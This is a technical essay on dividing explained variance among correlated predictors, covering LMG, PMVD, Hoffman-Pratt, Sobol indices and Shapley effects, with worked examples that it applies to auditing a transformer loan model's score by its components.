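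The PMVD share is also an average over orders, but with unequal weights. With two predictors, each order's weight is inversely proportional to what the second predictor adds. X₂ adds 0.75 after X₁, and X₁ adds 3 after X₂, so the weights are in the ratio 1/0.75 to 1/3. Scaled to sum to 1, they are 0.8 for the order that starts with X₁ and 0.2 for the other, and X₁ gets 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.6.

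| Measure | X₁ | X₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered first | 6.25 | 4 | 10.25 |
| Entered last | 3 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Squared coefficient | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| LMG | 4.625 | 2.375 | 7 |
| Hoffman-Pratt | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| PMVD | 5.6 | 1.4 | 7 |

In *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, Grömping (2007) derives general formulas for LMG and PMVD that show how the last three rows differ. All three methods start with the squared coefficients, 4 and 1, and divide the mixed term of 2 between the predictors. Hoffman-Pratt and LMG both split it equally, but LMG then moves ½(4 − 1)ρ² = 0.375 from the predictor with the larger coefficient to the other. PMVD divides the mixed term in the ratio 4 to 1.

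LMG and PMVD look even more alike in the two-player formulas of *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022). Both methods first give each predictor what it adds when it enters last, here 3 and 0.75, which leaves 3.25 of the 7. LMG divides this remainder equally, while PMVD divides it in proportion to what each predictor has already received.

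Textbooks often draw explained variance as two overlapping circles. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) uses such a diagram to show that some measures count the overlap twice and others leave it out. In our example the overlap is 3.25, and the entered-first amounts count it twice. The paper attributes the double counting to squared standardized coefficients, but here those sum to less than 7. The diagram can fail when the correlation is negative. At ρ = −0.5, X₁ explains 2.25 alone and 3 when it enters last, so the overlap would need an area of −0.75.

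### From Hoffman to Feldman

*The Importance of Variable Importance* (Coleman, 2022) traces the first measure of this kind to Sewall Wright's 1921 work on causal paths. The modern dispute began in 1960, when P. J. Hoffman proposed the product of coefficient and correlation as a measure in an article about clinical judgment, mainly because the products sum to R² even when the predictors are correlated. But some products can be negative, and J. H. Ward rejected the method in 1962.

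In the same year, W. A. Gibson suggested replacing the predictors with the closest possible set of uncorrelated variables and squaring their coefficients. In the example, this gives X₁ about 4.8. But when the predictors are strongly correlated, the substitutes can be quite unlike the originals.

R. B. Darlington reviewed the available measures in 1968 and also rejected Hoffman's. Darlington used the term "usefulness" for the gain in explained variance when a predictor enters the model last. Usefulness ranks predictors in the same order as the size of their t-statistics, the standard test of whether a coefficient is zero. Darlington saw merit in usefulness for prediction and some value in the plain correlation with the outcome, which doesn't depend on the other predictors.

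Lindeman, Merenda and Gold published the average over all orders in a 1980 textbook. It spread slowly, and Grömping suggests this was because its justification was ad hoc and it needed too much computation. A model with ten predictors requires 1,024 regressions. William Kruskal made the method better known in 1987, although he mainly recommended a variant whose shares don't add up to the total explained variance.

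Also in 1987, John Pratt revived Hoffman's product with a set of axioms that no other measure satisfies. One axiom requires that when predictors are merged into their weighted sum, the sum receives their combined share. Take three predictors with coefficients of 1 and correlations of 0.5, which explain a variance of 6. By symmetry, each gets 2 under any of the three methods. If the analyst replaces the first two with their sum, Hoffman-Pratt gives the sum 4, as the axiom requires, but LMG gives it only 3.67. Grömping (2015) argues in *Variable importance in regression models* that the axiom is plausible only for uncorrelated predictors, because merging changes how the group correlates with the rest. Thomas, Kwan and Zumbo (2018) replied on Pratt's behalf in *In defense of Pratt's variable importance axioms*. Even if the axiom is disputed, an analyst who has to report shares for both groups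 and their members has a practical reason to want the property.

The LMG average reappeared several times. Chevan and Sutherland called it "hierarchical partitioning" in 1991 and extended it to other kinds of regression. John Stufken pointed out in 1992 that it was the Shapley value. In 1993 David Budescu introduced "dominance analysis", which assigns the same shares and also checks whether one predictor adds more than another regardless of which other predictors are in the model. Lipovetsky and Conklin arrived at the average again in 2001, from game theory. Gibson's method also reappeared in 2011, when Zuber and Strimmer proposed it as CAR scores.

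Rediscovery shows that averaging over orders comes naturally to people with this problem. But it is weak evidence that the average is right, because most of them started from the same position: order matters, and they had no reason to prefer one order.

Barry Feldman did have a reason. In 2005 Feldman argued that a predictor with a coefficient of zero is spurious and should receive nothing, and designed PMVD to guarantee this. With more than two predictors, the weight of an order is

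1 / (product, over every step except the last, of the variance still unexplained after that step),

rescaled so that the weights of all orders sum to 1. Here "unexplained" means the gap between what the predictors so far explain and what the full set explains. If a predictor adds nothing once the others are in, every order that puts it last has a gap close to zero and a huge weight. In the limit, only orders that put the zero-coefficient predictors last count, and those predictors get nothing.

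The weights can be very uneven. For three predictors with coefficients of 4, 1 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, Grömping calculates that the order from largest to smallest gets a weight of 0.828, whereas LMG would give it one sixth.

### Four criteria

Grömping's 2007 article compares the measures by four criteria from the earlier literature:

- Proper decomposition: the shares sum to the explained variance.
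- Non-negativity: no share is below zero.
- Exclusion: a predictor with a coefficient of zero gets a share of zero.
- Inclusion: a predictor with a nonzero coefficient gets a nonzero share.

Changing one number at a time in the two-predictor example reveals most of the failures. At ρ = −0.5, X₂ has a covariance of 1 − 1 = 0 with Y, so the Hoffman-Pratt share of X₂ is 0 even though its coefficient is 1. This violates inclusion. At ρ = −0.8, the covariance and the share are both −0.6, and X₁ gets 2.4, although the two predictors together explain only 1.8.

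The example for exclusion again uses ρ = 0.5, but the coefficient of X₂ is 0. The explained variance is 4, all of it through X₁. X₂ alone explains (2 × 0.5)² = 1 because it is correlated with X₁, so LMG gives it half of that, 0.5. Hoffman-Pratt and PMVD give X₂ a share of 0.

| Measure | Proper decomposition | Non-negativity | Exclusion | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entered first | No | Yes | No | No |
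| Entered last | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Squared coefficient | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One fixed order | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hoffman-Pratt | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| LMG | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| PMVD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only PMVD passes all four. It can't also satisfy the four axioms of the previous section, because only the Shapley value does. PMVD violates additivity.

Exclusion is stricter than the null player axiom. A null player adds nothing to any set of predictors. In the last example, X₂ adds nothing to X₁ but explains 1 on its own, so it isn't a null player. LMG can therefore satisfy the null player axiom while violating exclusion.

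The failures of Hoffman-Pratt have a game-theoretic explanation. Owen and Prieur (2016) note in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* that the covariance of one term with the whole sum is also a Shapley value, for a different value function. The analyst keeps the original coefficients instead of refitting the regression for each set of predictors, and takes the variance of the sum of the terms in the set. In the main example this gives 4 for X₁, 1 for X₂ and 7 for both, so the Shapley values are 5 and 2. Adding a term can also lower the variance. At ρ = −0.8, adding X₂ to X₁ lowers it from 4 to 1.8 because the two terms partly cancel, and X₂'s share is negative. A negative share makes no sense as an amount of predictive information, but it accurately describes a term that offsets the others.

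Grömping regards the first two criteria as indispensable and therefore drops Hoffman-Pratt. That leaves LMG and PMVD, which differ only on exclusion.

### What a zero coefficient means

Grömping's argument against requiring exclusion uses two causal graphs with three predictors. In the first, X₁ influences X₂ and X₃, and all three influence Y directly. In the second, X₁ and X₂ swap roles, so X₂ influences X₁ and X₃. Both graphs lead to the same regression equation. Deleting the direct arrow from X₁ to Y makes the coefficient of X₁ zero in both graphs.

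Suppose the outcome is how reliably people repay loans. In the first graph, X₁ could be schooling, which raises income and savings and affects repayment only through them. Its coefficient is zero because income and savings already account for its whole effect. In the second graph, X₁ could be the price of someone's car, which depends on income but has no effect on repayment. A share of zero seems right for the car's price, but it seems wrong for schooling if the purpose is to find out what affects repayment.

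For example, suppose there are two predictors and Y = 2X₂ + error, where X₁ has a coefficient of zero and a correlation of 0.5 with X₂. The explained variance is 4.

| | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ influences X₂ (enter X₁ first) | 1 | 3 |
| X₂ influences X₁ (enter X₂ first) | 0 | 4 |
| LMG | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| PMVD | 0 | 4 |

PMVD matches the second graph exactly but doesn't match the first at all, while LMG is halfway between them. Grömping describes LMG's tendency to even out shares as a precaution against uncertainty about the causal structure. In this small case, LMG takes that precaution by averaging over the two possible directions of influence. An analyst who knows the direction doesn't need the precaution and can use the corresponding order, as asymmetric Shapley values do.

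Coleman recommends LMG for explanation and PMVD for prediction. This is a reasonable summary of Grömping's view, but "explanation" is too strong, because LMG allows for every causal structure and doesn't identify which one is correct.

### How much the shares vary from sample to sample

So far the coefficients and correlations have been exact. In practice the analyst estimates them from data, and a measure that swings widely between samples is of little use. Grömping tested this by simulation with four predictors, drawing 500 samples for each setting. The settings varied in

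- the correlations, from −0.9 to 0.9 where neighbouring predictors were most alike, and from −0.3 to 0.9 where all pairs were equally correlated;
- the coefficients, with seven patterns such as (1, 1, 1, 1), (4, 1, 1, 0.3) and (4, 1, 0, 0);
- the distribution of the predictors, normal or skewed;
- the sample size, 100 or 1,000;
- the true R², 0.25, 0.5 or 0.9.

Grömping measured the spread of each estimated share by its interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the 500 results. PMVD shares varied distinctly more than LMG shares when predictors were positively correlated, and sometimes when correlations were strongly negative. They varied slightly less when correlations were moderately negative, and they were very stable for predictors with a true coefficient of zero. PMVD's advantages were much smaller than its disadvantages, so Grömping prefers LMG on variability.

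The limit as ρ approaches 1 in the main example suggests why. The explained variance approaches 9, and LMG's shares both approach 4.5, an equal split that doesn't depend on the coefficients. PMVD's shares approach 7.2 and 1.8, a split that depends entirely on the coefficients. But when two predictors are almost identical, the data provide very little information about their separate coefficients, so PMVD relies most on the coefficients when they are least certain.

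The analyst can estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeating the calculation on samples drawn from the data with replacement. Grömping found that some bootstrap intervals for LMG were too narrow, missing the true share up to about twice as often as they should have.

An example in Grömping's 2015 review uses data on 182 Swiss provinces from the 1880s to explain fertility by farm employment, army exam results, education, religion and infant mortality. With the fixed-order method excluded, every measure ranks education first, and most rank exam results second. But the amounts differ greatly. PMVD and Hoffman-Pratt give education a large share and exam results a much smaller one, while LMG shifts much of education's share to exam results. The choice among these measures therefore changes the percentages in this example, but not which predictor comes first.

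Grömping's *Relative Importance for Linear Regression in R* describes relaimpo, a software package that offers six measures, and recommends LMG and PMVD. Running both takes little extra effort, and a large gap between them is a sign that the answer depends on how one treats the correlations. (PMVD was under patent in the United States, so the package provided it only to users elsewhere.)

### The case against dividing at all

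Some statisticians doubted that dividing explained variance was worthwhile. Andrew Ehrenberg published a comment in 1990 titled "The Unimportance of Relative Importance". Stufken and Ronald Christensen expressed reservations in their 1992 responses to hierarchical partitioning. Grömping concedes much of the criticism. People who ask for a division of R² often want to know which predictor to change, and a theory of how the variables affect one another would help them far more.

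We can learn little about this from the shares, as the main example shows. Suppose someone either holds X₁ constant for everyone or assigns its values at random with the same variance as before. The table shows how far the explained variance would then fall from 7 if the rest of the system still worked the same way.

| Intervention | If X₁ influences X₂ | If X₂ influences X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Hold X₁ constant | 6.25 | 6 |
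| Assign X₁ at random | 0 | 2 |

If X₂ influences X₁, for instance, randomly assigning X₁ breaks the correlation between them, so the mixed term of 2 disappears and 4 + 1 = 5 remains. If X₁ influences X₂, the correlation remains and nothing changes. None of the four results equals 4.625, 5 or 5.6, and no rule for dividing the 7 could predict all of them, because they differ even though the original data are the same. Grömping notes more generally that an intervention may change the correlations among the predictors as well as the predictor it targets.

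Variance shares also leave out the average level of the outcome. A predictor that raises every outcome by the same amount explains no variance, however large the amount. In 1982, Christopher Achen proposed a separate measure of a predictor's contribution to the average level, which he called level importance. It is the predictor's coefficient times its mean.

Grömping still defends the shares as a rough guide when no agreed causal theory is available, because predictors with large shares are natural candidates for anyone trying to influence the outcome. It is reasonable to use the shares to choose what to try first, but they don't predict the result of changing a predictor. In 2015, Grömping predicted that there would never be an agreed, unique way to divide credit among correlated predictors.

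### Sobol indices and Shapley effects

All of this assumes that the outcome is a weighted sum. Engineers who study computer models, such as flood simulations, need measures that work for functions of any form. They usually start with the Sobol indices, which Ilya Sobol introduced in the early 1990s for independent inputs.

If the inputs are independent, the variance of any function splits into a separate part for each input, each pair and each larger group. Take

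f = 2X₁ + X₂ + X₁X₂,

where both inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The three terms are uncorrelated, with variances of 4, 1 and 1, so the total is 6. The first-order Sobol index of X₁ counts only its own part, 4/6. Its total Sobol index also counts every interaction it takes part in, which gives 5/6. First-order indices leave interactions out, and total indices count each one once for every input involved, so in general neither set sums to 1.

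In 2014, A.B. Owen proposed using the Shapley value instead, where a set's value is the variance of the best prediction from its inputs. This divides each interaction's variance equally among the inputs involved. X₁ gets 4.5/6 and X₂ gets 1.5/6, each between that input's two Sobol indices. Later authors named these values Shapley effects. For a linear function, they are the LMG shares.

Owen and Prieur argue for Shapley effects when the inputs are dependent, because the variance then no longer splits into separate parts. Generalized versions of the split exist, but they can give an input negative importance and require conditions that even correlated normal variables don't meet. Their example is a sea turtle's weight, with one input for whether the turtle is male and another for whether it is carrying eggs. Since no turtle is both, an analyst can't vary one input freely while holding the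 other fixed. Shapley effects still exist in this case, because they require only the variance of predictions from each set of inputs, and they are never negative.

Total Sobol indices also give odd results for dependent inputs. In *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, Cho and Joseph (2026) consider f = X₁ + X₂ with two perfectly correlated inputs. Once either input is known, the other adds nothing, so both total indices are 0. Similarly, single ablation gives 0 to a component with a complete backup. The Shapley effects of the two inputs are ½ each.

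The exclusion dispute came back with the new measures. If f = X₁ and X₂ has a correlation of ρ with X₁, the Shapley effect of X₂ is ρ²/2 of the variance, or about 40% at a correlation of 0.9, even though f does not depend on X₂. Researchers in the field call this "Shapley's joke". Owen and Prieur accept such results. They point out that if two inputs determine each other exactly, the output is equally a function of either one, so equal shares are reasonable.

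To detect irrelevant inputs, Herin and colleagues extended Feldman's idea to nonlinear functions. Their proportional marginal effects use PMVD's weighting with total Sobol indices as the value function. They prove that the largest set of inputs the function doesn't need gets exactly zero, provided that no input is an exact function of the others. Unlike the Shapley value, the proportional version depends on whether one counts what a set explains alone or what is lost without it. In the main example, it would give X₁ about 4.27 instead of 5.6 if it used the entered-first amounts of 6.25 and 4 in place of 3 and 0.75.

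Cho and Joseph illustrate the gap between Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects with f = X₁ + X₂ + 0.001X₃, where X₃ has a correlation of 0.9 with X₁ and X₂ is independent of both. X₃ has a Shapley effect of 0.2028 and a proportional marginal effect of 0.0000005. Both figures are correct. X₃ alone provides a lot of information about the output, but it adds almost none once X₁ and X₂ are known. Herin and colleagues recommend reporting both measures, since an input with a large Shapley effect and a proportional marginal effect of zero must be important because of its correlations with other inputs.

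With real data, noise makes every estimated index nonzero, so irrelevant inputs are no longer excluded automatically. Cho and Joseph's method, published in October 2026, first selects the inputs that improve prediction and then divides the variance among those alone. This also saves computation. But the result depends on the selection step, and an input that it wrongly discards gets no share of the variance.

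### Yes-or-no outcomes and counts

Variance is a less natural measure of fit when the outcome is a yes-or-no decision or a count. Generalized linear models handle such outcomes by applying a fixed function to the weighted sum, as logistic regression does to turn it into a probability. Chevan and Sutherland had already suggested averaging over orders for these models in 1991, but analysts used various measures of fit, and how meaningful the shares are depends on the measure.

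Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, set out what the measure should satisfy. It should never fall when a predictor enters, it should be 0 with no predictors and 1 for a perfect fit, and it should have a clear interpretation. They recommend the Kullback-Leibler R². It is based on the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the data:

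Explained deviance, a likelihood-based counterpart of explained variance, is the model's gain in log-likelihood over a model with no predictors, divided by the gain a perfect fit would achieve over that same model.

For ordinary linear regression, this is the usual R², and its Shapley values are the LMG shares. For yes-or-no outcomes, it equals McFadden's R², an older and widely used measure.

The Kullback-Leibler R² and McFadden's R² differ for counts, and Acemoglu and colleagues show the consequences with data on doctor visits. Nine predictors together reach a Kullback-Leibler R² of 0.221. The number of days on which illness limited a person's activities has the largest share, 0.125, but its share of McFadden's R² is only 0.088. It accounts for about 57% of the explained part under either measure, but McFadden's R² can't exceed 0.71 for these data, so 0.088 understates how close the predictor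 comes to a perfect fit.

Using the log-likelihood itself causes a different problem. In a second example, on car insurance claims, the full model's log-likelihood is −1,453, but the predictors' contributions sum to 9.6, which is the improvement over a model with no predictors. The contributions still rank the predictors correctly, but they are not shares of −1,453.

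## Dividing the variance of a transformer's score

A bank's risk department may want to know why its loan assistant refuses some applicants and accepts others. It then has to divide the variance of the score over a set of applications, and so again faces the statisticians' problem of correlated parts. A transformer is easier than a regression in one respect, because direct logit attribution already gives the score as an exact sum and no coefficients need estimating.

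### Covariance shares

For each application, let Tᵢ be component i's direct logit attribution, cᵢ · u / σ, with σ frozen at its value in that run. The score S is then T₁ + … + Tₙ on every application. Covariance distributes over a sum, so

Var(S) = Cov(S, S) = Cov(T₁, S) + … + Cov(Tₙ, S).

The term Cov(Tᵢ, S) is component i's covariance share. It equals the component's variance plus the sum of its covariances with the other components. In regression terms, it is the Hoffman-Pratt product when the outcome has no error and every coefficient is 1.

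As Owen and Prieur noted, this share is a Shapley value if a set is worth the variance of its partial sum. Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari (2018), in *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value*, give a short proof, which they developed to divide the risk of an investment portfolio among its assets. When component i joins a set J, the value changes by

Var(Tᵢ) + 2 × [sum of Cov(Tᵢ, Tⱼ) over every j in J].

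Any given j comes before i in exactly half of all orders. Averaging over orders therefore halves each doubled covariance and leaves

φᵢ = Var(Tᵢ) + [sum of Cov(Tᵢ, Tⱼ) over every other j] = Cov(Tᵢ, S).

The proof holds however the terms are distributed. It also avoids the computation that Shapley values usually require. For GPT-2 small, the auditor runs the model normally once per application and then computes 156 covariances, whereas exact LMG shares would require the explained variance of 2¹⁵⁶ sets of terms.

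Covariance shares also add up across groups, as Pratt's axiom requires, so the share of a layer's attention is the sum of its heads' shares. But individual shares can be large even when the group's share is small. In an example from Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues, three terms are identical, each with a variance of 1, and a fourth is the negative of each. The fourth term's share is −2, and each of the others has a share of 2. If the fourth is merged with any one of the others, the pair's share is 0, because the two always cancel.

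### Two components that offset each other

Suppose a score is the sum of two components' terms, which have variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of −1.5. When the first term moves the score one unit further towards "deny", the second moves it 0.375 units the other way on average. The score's variance is 4 + 1 + 2(−1.5) = 2.

The covariance shares are 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 for the first component and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 for the second.

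LMG shares value a set of terms by the variance that a regression on those terms explains. The first term alone explains 2.5²/4 = 1.5625, the second alone explains (−0.5)²/1 = 0.25, and both together explain the full variance of 2. Averaging the variance each term adds over the two orders of entry gives about 1.66 for the first term and 0.34 for the second.

| What a set is worth | First alone | Second alone | Both | First's share | Second's share |
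|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of its sum | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Variance it explains | 1.56 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.66 | 0.34 |
| Standard deviation of its sum | 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.21 | 0.21 |

Every row is a Shapley value, so the four axioms don't determine whether the second component's share is positive or negative. In the first row, adding the second component to the first lowers the value from 4 to 2. In the second row, adding a component can never lower the value, because an extra predictor can't reduce the variance a regression explains.

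The last row is more surprising because it differs from the first only by a square root. Hagan, Lesniewski and colleagues (2021), in *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value*, know of no simple formula for dividing a standard deviation. They approximate each share by dividing the covariance share by the total standard deviation, so it always has the same sign as the covariance share. Here that would give the second component −0.35 instead of 0.21. In their simulation of 25 risk factors, three had negative shares of the variance, but two of these had sampled shares of the standard deviation slightly above zero.

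### What a negative share means

Grömping would reject covariance shares because they can be negative. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues interpret a negative share as a reward for hedging, since an asset that falls when the others rise makes the portfolio safer.

The hedging interpretation fits the example. If the auditor holds the second term at its average and leaves the first alone, the variance of the score rises from 2 to 4. In general, holding term i at its average changes the variance by

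Var(Tᵢ) − 2 Cov(Tᵢ, S).

If a component's share is negative, holding it at its average always raises the variance, so the component was making the scores more alike. A component with a positive share can also do this. If the covariance were −0.8 instead of −1.5, the second component's share would be +0.2, but holding it at its average would still raise the variance, from 3.4 to 4. The share also doesn't measure the size of this rise. With the covariance at −1.5, the share was −0.5 and the variance rose by 2.

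So the minus sign correctly shows that the second component offsets the first, but a component can't explain −25% of the variation. LMG's figure of 17% is a possible amount of explained variation, but it doesn't show the offsetting.

Transformers often have components that offset others, such as the erasing heads in GELU-4L. Bouger and colleagues likewise found that some heads in their prompt-injection classifier favoured the "injection" class and others favoured "benign".

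A third option is to ignore the covariances. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) argues that the influence of a part of a linear model should be its own variance. It proves that variance is the only measure, up to a constant factor, that is non-negative, positive for every part that varies, and additive for uncorrelated parts. In the example, this gives 4 and 1, which sum to 5 rather than 2. The measure is therefore awkward for dividing credit, but it is useful for finding discrimination. If one head writes something that depends on race and a later head cancels most of it, the first head's variance stays large.

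### Constant pushes

A head that adds 3 to the score on every application has no variance and no covariance with anything, so its share of the variance is zero. Removing it could still change most of the decisions. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, and the assistant refuses whenever the score is above 0. It refuses about 76% of applicants. If the head were removed and the other components' outputs stayed the same, it would refuse about 8%.

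The same thing can happen to components that vary a lot. In the toy model, let A and C each be on for half of the applications, independently. A writes 4 or 0, and its backup B writes 4 whenever A doesn't. A and B each have a variance of 4, but their covariance is −4, so both get a share of 0 and C gets the whole variance of 1. LMG gives the same answer, which is correct because A and B together add 4 to every score and so explain none of the differences between scores. But removing both would lower every score by 4.

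The remedy is to report each component's average term next to its variance share. The averages sum to the average score, and the shares sum to the score's variance. The averages correspond to Achen's level importance. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues combine the two measures for an investor who values a portfolio at its mean return minus a constant times its variance. Each asset's Shapley value is then its own mean return minus that constant times its covariance share.

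Two components can also have opposite average effects without offsetting each other's variation. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that tell a model not to use a particular word. In the last layers, attention pushed against the word on average while the MLPs pushed towards it. If two such terms were −5 and +5 on every prompt, each would have a zero share of the variance.

A component that writes the same vector on every application still has a term that varies, because the normalization factor σ differs between runs. If the term averages 3 and σ varies by about a tenth, the term has a variance of about 0.09. The components that UNPACK found writing a constant vector in GPT-2's first layer would therefore get small shares of the variance rather than zero. An auditor could use one σ for all runs, but the terms would then sum to a slightly different score.

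### Variance measurements in real models

Few studies have split the variance of a transformer's output among its components. The closest is Konda's *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026). Konda trained 50 small two-layer transformers to sort elliptic curves into two classes, then wrote the difference between the two logits as a sum over heads and MLPs. The attention heads together accounted for less than 15% of the variance, and the second layer's MLP made the largest contributions.

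Konda gives a formula for the terms but not for the 15%, and the percentage could depend heavily on how covariance is treated. In the two-component example, the second component's percentage is 20% if we divide its variance by the sum of both variances, 50% if we divide it by the variance of the score, 17% under LMG and −25% as a covariance share.

Konda's models also show that a component's share of the variance can differ from how much it writes. The second layer's MLP signals one of the classes mostly by not pushing towards the other. The relevant neurons write very little on curves of the first class, but their variance share includes the difference between pushing and not pushing.

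*Beyond Importance* measured something related for the 24 attention and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. It replaced a block's output with the same block's output on a similar prompt and computed

average of (score − score after the swap)² / (2 × variance of the score).

If the terms were uncorrelated and later components didn't respond, this index would equal the block's share of the variance. Neither condition holds in practice, so the indices needn't sum to 1. In the example, swapping in terms from random applications would give the first component an index of 2, because the swap breaks the offset. The paper treats any index above 1 as a warning that the swap has created states that don't normally occur in the model.

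On 500 pairs of factual prompts, the first MLP had the highest index, 0.181, followed by the attention in layer 9 at 0.044. In the paper's control, replacing the first MLP's output with random noise still gave an index of 0.101, so more than half of the original figure might come from simply disturbing the model. The paper also computes the index with zeros in place of the swapped output, which captures any part of a component's output that is the same for every prompt and that swapping would miss.

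An older study, *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), removed variation directly. It took the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and replaced the direct effects of all the MLPs with their averages over a large set of images. Classification accuracy fell by only 1 to 3%. The MLPs' average effects remained, so the result means that variation in their direct effects matters little for the classification. In Konda's models an MLP dominated, so there is no general rule about which kind of component explains more of the variance.

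Other published percentages concern quantities inside the model. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that eight pairs of learned features explained 62% of the variance in one circuit's attention scores over 100 prompts. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) reports that one term supplied 76 to 91% of the standard deviation of each head's attention scores. Standard deviations don't add, so subtracting these percentages from 100% doesn't give the remaining terms' share. For example, two uncorrelated terms with standard deviations of 3 and 4 have a sum with a standard deviation of 5, so their percentages would be 60% and 80%.

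Theory has not gone much further. *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026) splits the error of multi-head attention into bias, variance and the covariance between heads, but lists covariance across layers as an open problem. An auditor would need that cross-layer covariance for heads that erase what earlier layers wrote.

### The choice of decisions

A component's variance share depends on both the model and the set of decisions being audited. Suppose one head responds to income and another to debts, and their terms are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1. The income head's share is 80%. If the same model is used at a branch whose applicants all have similar incomes, the variance of the income term might be only 0.4, and the head's share would drop to 29% if the variance of the debt term stayed at 1.

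Richard Lewontin raised this problem in genetics in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006). He criticized heritability, the share of a trait's variance that geneticists attribute to genes, and its use as a guide to what changing the environment could achieve. If two men lay bricks, Lewontin wrote, one can fairly count the bricks each has laid. But if one of them only prepares the mortar, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick is absurd. Geneticists avoided this problem by dividing up deviations from the population average instead of the trait itself. But the results of this "local analysis" depend on the genotypes and environments that happen to be in the population. A gene can have a small share because it has little effect on the trait, or because nearly everyone has the same version.

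Lewontin also showed that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation. If some genotypes are much more sensitive to heat than others, keeping every organism at a high temperature can make them differ more than they did when the temperature varied.

Components can behave the same way. Suppose head A writes nothing along the answer direction but marks low incomes for a later head B. For marked applicants, B writes +3 if their debts are heavy and −3 if they are light. For everyone else, it writes 0. If half the applicants have low incomes, and half of each income group have heavy debts, the variance of B's term is 4.5. Fixing A's output at "low income" makes B respond to everyone's debts, which doubles the variance to 9. Fixing it at "high income" reduces the variance to 0. A's covariance share is 0 in all three cases because its projection onto the answer direction is always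 0.

Lewontin allowed one exception, for causes whose effects add up. This exception applies to the final sum that gives a transformer's score, where changing a term by 1 always changes the score by 1, so the terms can be counted like bricks. But the terms come from components that respond to the prompt and to each other, and those responses interact, so the exception doesn't extend to the components. Additivity also doesn't determine the percentages, as the example of the two bank branches shows.

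Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples don't clearly separate effects from measurable factors, which hides how hard it is to get from differences in a trait to the genetic and environmental factors behind them. An auditor faces the same difficulty, since a head's share is in units of the score and doesn't identify which field of the application made the head vary. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, accepts that one factor can be responsible for more of a population's variation than another, even when dividing credit in a single case makes no sense, but argues that analysis of variance is the wrong tool for measuring that responsibility.

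How much shares change with the sample has to be tested, and the answer depends on what one measures. When *Beyond Importance* broke its index down by type of fact, the first MLP scored 0.93 on questions about who owns something, 0.57 on occupations and 0.35 on genres, but 0.10 or less on half of the 22 types. The denominator for all these figures is the variance over the full set of prompts. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) changed one variable of an equation at a time and measured how much the output of each of 16 heads varied. Two heads varied strongly only when the first variable changed, so they would have appeared inactive in a sample that kept it constant.

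*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) found that the wording of the prompt template explained more of the variance in next-token logits than the question did, in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. A study using templates that differed less from one another could well find the reverse.

*Contribution Weights* (2026) measured how well attention weights and the geometry of the value vectors explain the variation in tokens' contributions to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and found very similar results on educational web pages and school mathematics problems. That relationship is largely built into the formula for attention, which may be why it holds on both data sets. A head's share of the variance in refusals, however, depends on the applicants, so a bank should compute it on its own applications and again when the mix of applicants changes.

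## Axioms, impossibility results and benchmarks

The definitions so far can assign different contributions to the same component for the same refusal, and they satisfy different axioms. In the table, the inputs are the component outputs, the reference is fixed and σ is frozen.

| Definition | Completeness | Null player | Symmetry | Additivity | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance | Depends on order? |
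|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Length | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proximity share | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gradient times difference | No | Weaker | Weaker | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Weaker | Weaker | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but on the path |
| Single ablation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if removals accumulate |
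| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it averages all orders |
| One fixed order of entry | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Weaker" means the method satisfies the version of the axiom for functions but not the stricter version for sets of components. The table omits covariance shares and LMG shares because they divide the variance of the score over many decisions. Both are Shapley values, so they satisfy the first four axioms for their own value functions.

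Projection and the Shapley value have identical rows, so these axioms give no reason to prefer one to the other. They can still give different numbers, because the axioms apply to whatever function the auditor chooses, and projection uses one in which no component responds to another. The toy model shows how much depends on this choice:

| Definition | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
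| Length | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Proximity share | 38% | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Gradient times activation, B held off | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Gradient times activation, B free | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, B held off | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients, B free, with its own share | 4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| Zero ablation, B held off | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Zero ablation, B free | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
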